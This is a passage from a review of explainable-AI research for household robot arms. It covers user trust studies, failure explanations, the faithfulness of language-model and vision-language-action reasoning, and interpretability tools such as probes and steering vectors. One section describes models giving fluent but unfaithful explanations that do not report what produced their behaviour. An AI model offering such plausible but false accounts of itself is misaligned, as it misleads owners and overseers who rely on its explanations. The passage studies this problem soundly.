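The plan raised trust (p = .027) and improved prediction (p = .004). The display of forces had no significant effect on either. The text summary improved prediction (p = .036) but not trust, and Edmonds and colleagues conclude that such summaries are not an effective way to gain trust. The result is more encouraging for understanding, since the text group predicted about 11 percentage points better than people with no explanation. The evidence for this is weaker than for the plan, and the effect might not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The text may even have improved prediction as much as the plan did, as a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs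 from 7 points in favour of the text to 16 in favour of the plan.

Edmonds and colleagues count prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust, on the assumption that people trust what they can predict. The results from their text group are a reason to treat prediction and trust separately. It is also unclear whether the higher trust ratings were better calibrated. Calibrated trust should depend on how often the robot opens bottles, but the plan doesn't show this, and all the groups had seen the robot succeed once and fail once. Part of the gain in prediction may have come from vocabulary, because the plan included the same kinds of action that people later had to choose from. A push on a cap is almost invisible on video, so someone who hasn't seen the word "push" on screen may not think of it.

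The display that people trusted also left out part of the robot's decision. The robot chose its actions by combining the plan with its sense of force, and on the bottle with the most complicated lock, force alone worked better than the plan alone. Edmonds and colleagues point out that the component that explains best need not be the one that performs best.

### Explaining a failure to someone who could fix it

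When a robot arm stops, its owner needs an explanation that tells her what to do. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested what such an explanation should contain. They recruited people online and excluded those who could already diagnose every failure, which left 70. Each participant first watched a simulated Fetch robot fail in six different ways to move an object in a kitchen, with no explanation. Participants were then split into five groups and saw twelve more failures, with each group getting a different kind of explanation or none. After each failure, they chose its cause and a solution.

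| Explanation | Example when another object is in the way |
|---|---|
| Failed action | It could not find the object |
| Failed action and context | It could not find the object, which is hidden from view |
| Failed action and history | It finished scanning but could not find the object |
| All of these | It finished scanning but could not find the object, which is hidden from view |

People who were given the context, which explained why the robot couldn't do an action, improved more at naming the cause than people who got no explanation (p = .0012) or were told only which action it couldn't do (p = .014). They also improved more at choosing a solution than people who got no explanation (p = .007).

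Das and colleagues recommend including the history as well. But the significant differences they report are between explanations with history and no explanation, and about half the people who got the history also got the context, so it is uncertain whether adding "It finished scanning" helps. The test of causes was also fairly easy for anyone who had just read the cause in the explanation. Choosing the solution took one more step, but nobody had to carry it out, and a person who knows that a cup is too far away might still push it somewhere worse.

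In a second study with 41 people, a neural network wrote the explanations for failures in an office. As in the first study, people who read explanations named causes better than those who had none (p = .0005), but the improvement in choosing solutions was not quite significant (p = .060). Das and colleagues found no significant difference between these explanations and ones they had written by hand, but with only 12 to 15 people in each group, they could easily have missed one. They had also trained ten networks and used the one that performed best on the same office scenes. The ten networks were right about 82% of the time on average. One mistake was to blame distance when something was hiding the object, and a person who believed that explanation would move the wrong thing.

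Das's robot gave an explanation only when one of its actions returned an error. Such an explanation would therefore give no warning about a clear tumbler, just as seeing the robot fail to lift a pot would give none.

### Convincing and unfaithful

The most serious difficulty with explanations in words is that a mistaken one can be as fluent as a correct one, and large language models make this worse. Suppose the arm carries every mug, full or empty, at the average speed it learned from its owner's demonstrations. She asks why it carries an empty mug so slowly, and a language model in the app generates an answer from the camera picture: "The mug may be full, and I don't want to spill anything." She would be satisfied with that answer from a person. The explanation is plausible but not faithful, because it doesn't report what produced the behaviour.

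A language model learns to write text that resembles what people write, and often what they approve of. If it is a separate program from the policy, it has no access to the computation that moved the arm. Its explanation is then a guess, though possibly a good one, based on the same picture and movement that the owner can see.

Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before they move, which sounds more trustworthy because the same network produces both. *Do What You Say* (2025) gives the quantity that training reduces in such a model:

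$$\lambda_{\text{reason}} L_{\text{reason}} + \lambda_{\text{act}} L_{\text{act}},$$

where $L_{\text{reason}}$ is the error in the text, $L_{\text{act}}$ is the error in the movement, and the $\lambda$s set how much each counts. Both errors can be small even if the movement doesn't depend on the text. The network writes its reasoning from the camera picture and the instruction, so it can also compute the movement directly from these and ignore what it has written. Nothing in the formula penalises it for that.

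Agreement between a robot's words and its movement doesn't show that the words reflect what produced the movement. If the model writes "I will pick up the plate" and the arm picks it up, the arm might have done so with no text at all. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), researchers who consider faithfulness usually test for this agreement. The paper also separates faithfulness from usefulness, since reasoning text can improve a robot's performance without being faithful.

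A better test is to change the text and see whether the robot's movement changes. *Fast ECoT* (2025) makes a model act after only the first $i$ steps of its reasoning and measures how far the resulting action $A_i$ is from the action $A$ it takes after all of them, $\lVert A_i - A \rVert_1$. A large distance means the later steps affect the action. The distance was notably small when the model had written no reasoning, so it chose much the same action without it. *Fast ECoT* suggests this is because the model was developed from an earlier one that acted without reasoning.

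In other models, the written reasoning does affect the robot's actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) describes an experiment with DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes its reasoning as plain text. The researchers gave it an instruction naming the wrong object, then replaced its reasoning with the text it had written for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the wrong instruction. In these tasks, only the words determined the goal, and across a wider set of tasks, corrupted reasoning hurt performance most in cases like these. An owner could therefore put some trust in DeepThinkVLA's text about which object the robot is going for, but less in its text about how the robot is getting there.

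People can't be expected to spot an unfaithful explanation by reading it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study in which people saw either genuine or unfaithful explanations of a language model's answers, and both groups rated the answers as equally trustworthy. In another study it describes, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a wrong answer can come with a faithful explanation, which may be the more useful combination because it shows where the reasoning failed. This research is about chatbots, and a robot's owner has an advantage over a chatbot's user because she can test an explanation by watching the robot. If it says its arm slows down when a mug is full, she can fill the mug, ask again and watch whether the arm slows down.

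Experiments with a correct explanation can't show how much harm an incorrect one would do. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people gave corrective demonstrations to a real robot arm under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching it try the task, and after it named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers made sure it always named the right feature, which is a sound way to test whether words can guide a teacher, but a robot arm in a kitchen would sometimes name the wrong one.

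### Reading the network instead

If a robot's words can't be trusted to report what moved it, a developer can look for the answer inside the network. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this with a method from research on language models. Each layer of the network contains a component whose output is a weighted sum,

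$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i.$$

The vectors $w_i$ are fixed after training, and the weights $f_i(x)$ depend on the input $x$. Each vector makes some words more likely, so the researchers could label it by the words it boosts most. In the model from which the robot model π0 was developed, these words for one vector included "mouse", "keyboard" and "clavier" (French for "keyboard"). After being trained to control robots, the model had about as many vectors with a recognisable meaning as before, although it now produced only movements.

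To test whether these meanings affect behaviour, Häon and colleagues set the weights of a group of vectors related to a word such as "slow" to a fixed value, whatever the camera showed. In simulation, "fast" vectors moved the gripper 28% further on average than "slow" ones. On a real arm, "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and "slow" vectors the slowest movements, while "high" and "fast" changed little. Randomly chosen vectors also had little effect, and adding the word to the instruction had less effect than changing the vectors. In the speed test, however, the arm made only the unaltered movements, while the computer recorded what the altered network would have done.

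This is stronger evidence than a sentence from a language model, because the researchers changed something inside the network and its output changed. But it shows only that the "slow" vectors *can* slow an arm down. To explain why an arm moved slowly last night, a developer would have to show that those vectors were active then and that the arm would have moved faster without them. Häon and colleagues also warn that a group of vectors may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that meanings can shift between models and tasks. An app that translated the group's activity into "I was being careful" could be wrong again.

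Later work uses more precise methods. A single vector often mixes several concepts, so *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the first network's activity into a long list of features. Nearly all the features are zero at any moment, which makes it easier for each one to represent a single concept. Häon and colleagues had avoided this method because it needs a lot of data. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses activation patching, in which researchers copy internal activity from one run into another to find which parts of the network change the robot's movement.

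A third tool is a probe, a small program trained to read one piece of information from a network's activity. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that probes could read how a model had connected its instruction to the scene more than 99% of the time, and it traces the fault to a later step, where the network turns this information into movement. A network can therefore hold the right information and still move the arm wrongly, so an app could correctly tell the owner "I know which cup you mean" and the robot could still bring her the wrong one.

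No one has yet shown that any of these tools helps non-experts understand a robot better. Häon and colleagues measured movements, not people's understanding. The 2026 papers also report results about networks, such as how accurately a probe reads them or how much of a robot's success returns after researchers edit its text. A suitable experiment would give one group of owners a readout from inside the network and another group a fluent explanation from a language model, then ask both to predict what the arm will do next.

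The tools could already help the arm's maker decide what to tell an owner. Suppose a developer trains a probe to read from the network whether there is a glass on the table. If the probe works with blue glasses but not clear ones, the information about clear glass probably never reaches the policy, and the owner should move the clear glasses herself. If the probe works with clear glasses too, the information reaches the policy but isn't being used, so five more demonstrations with glasses on the table might help after all.
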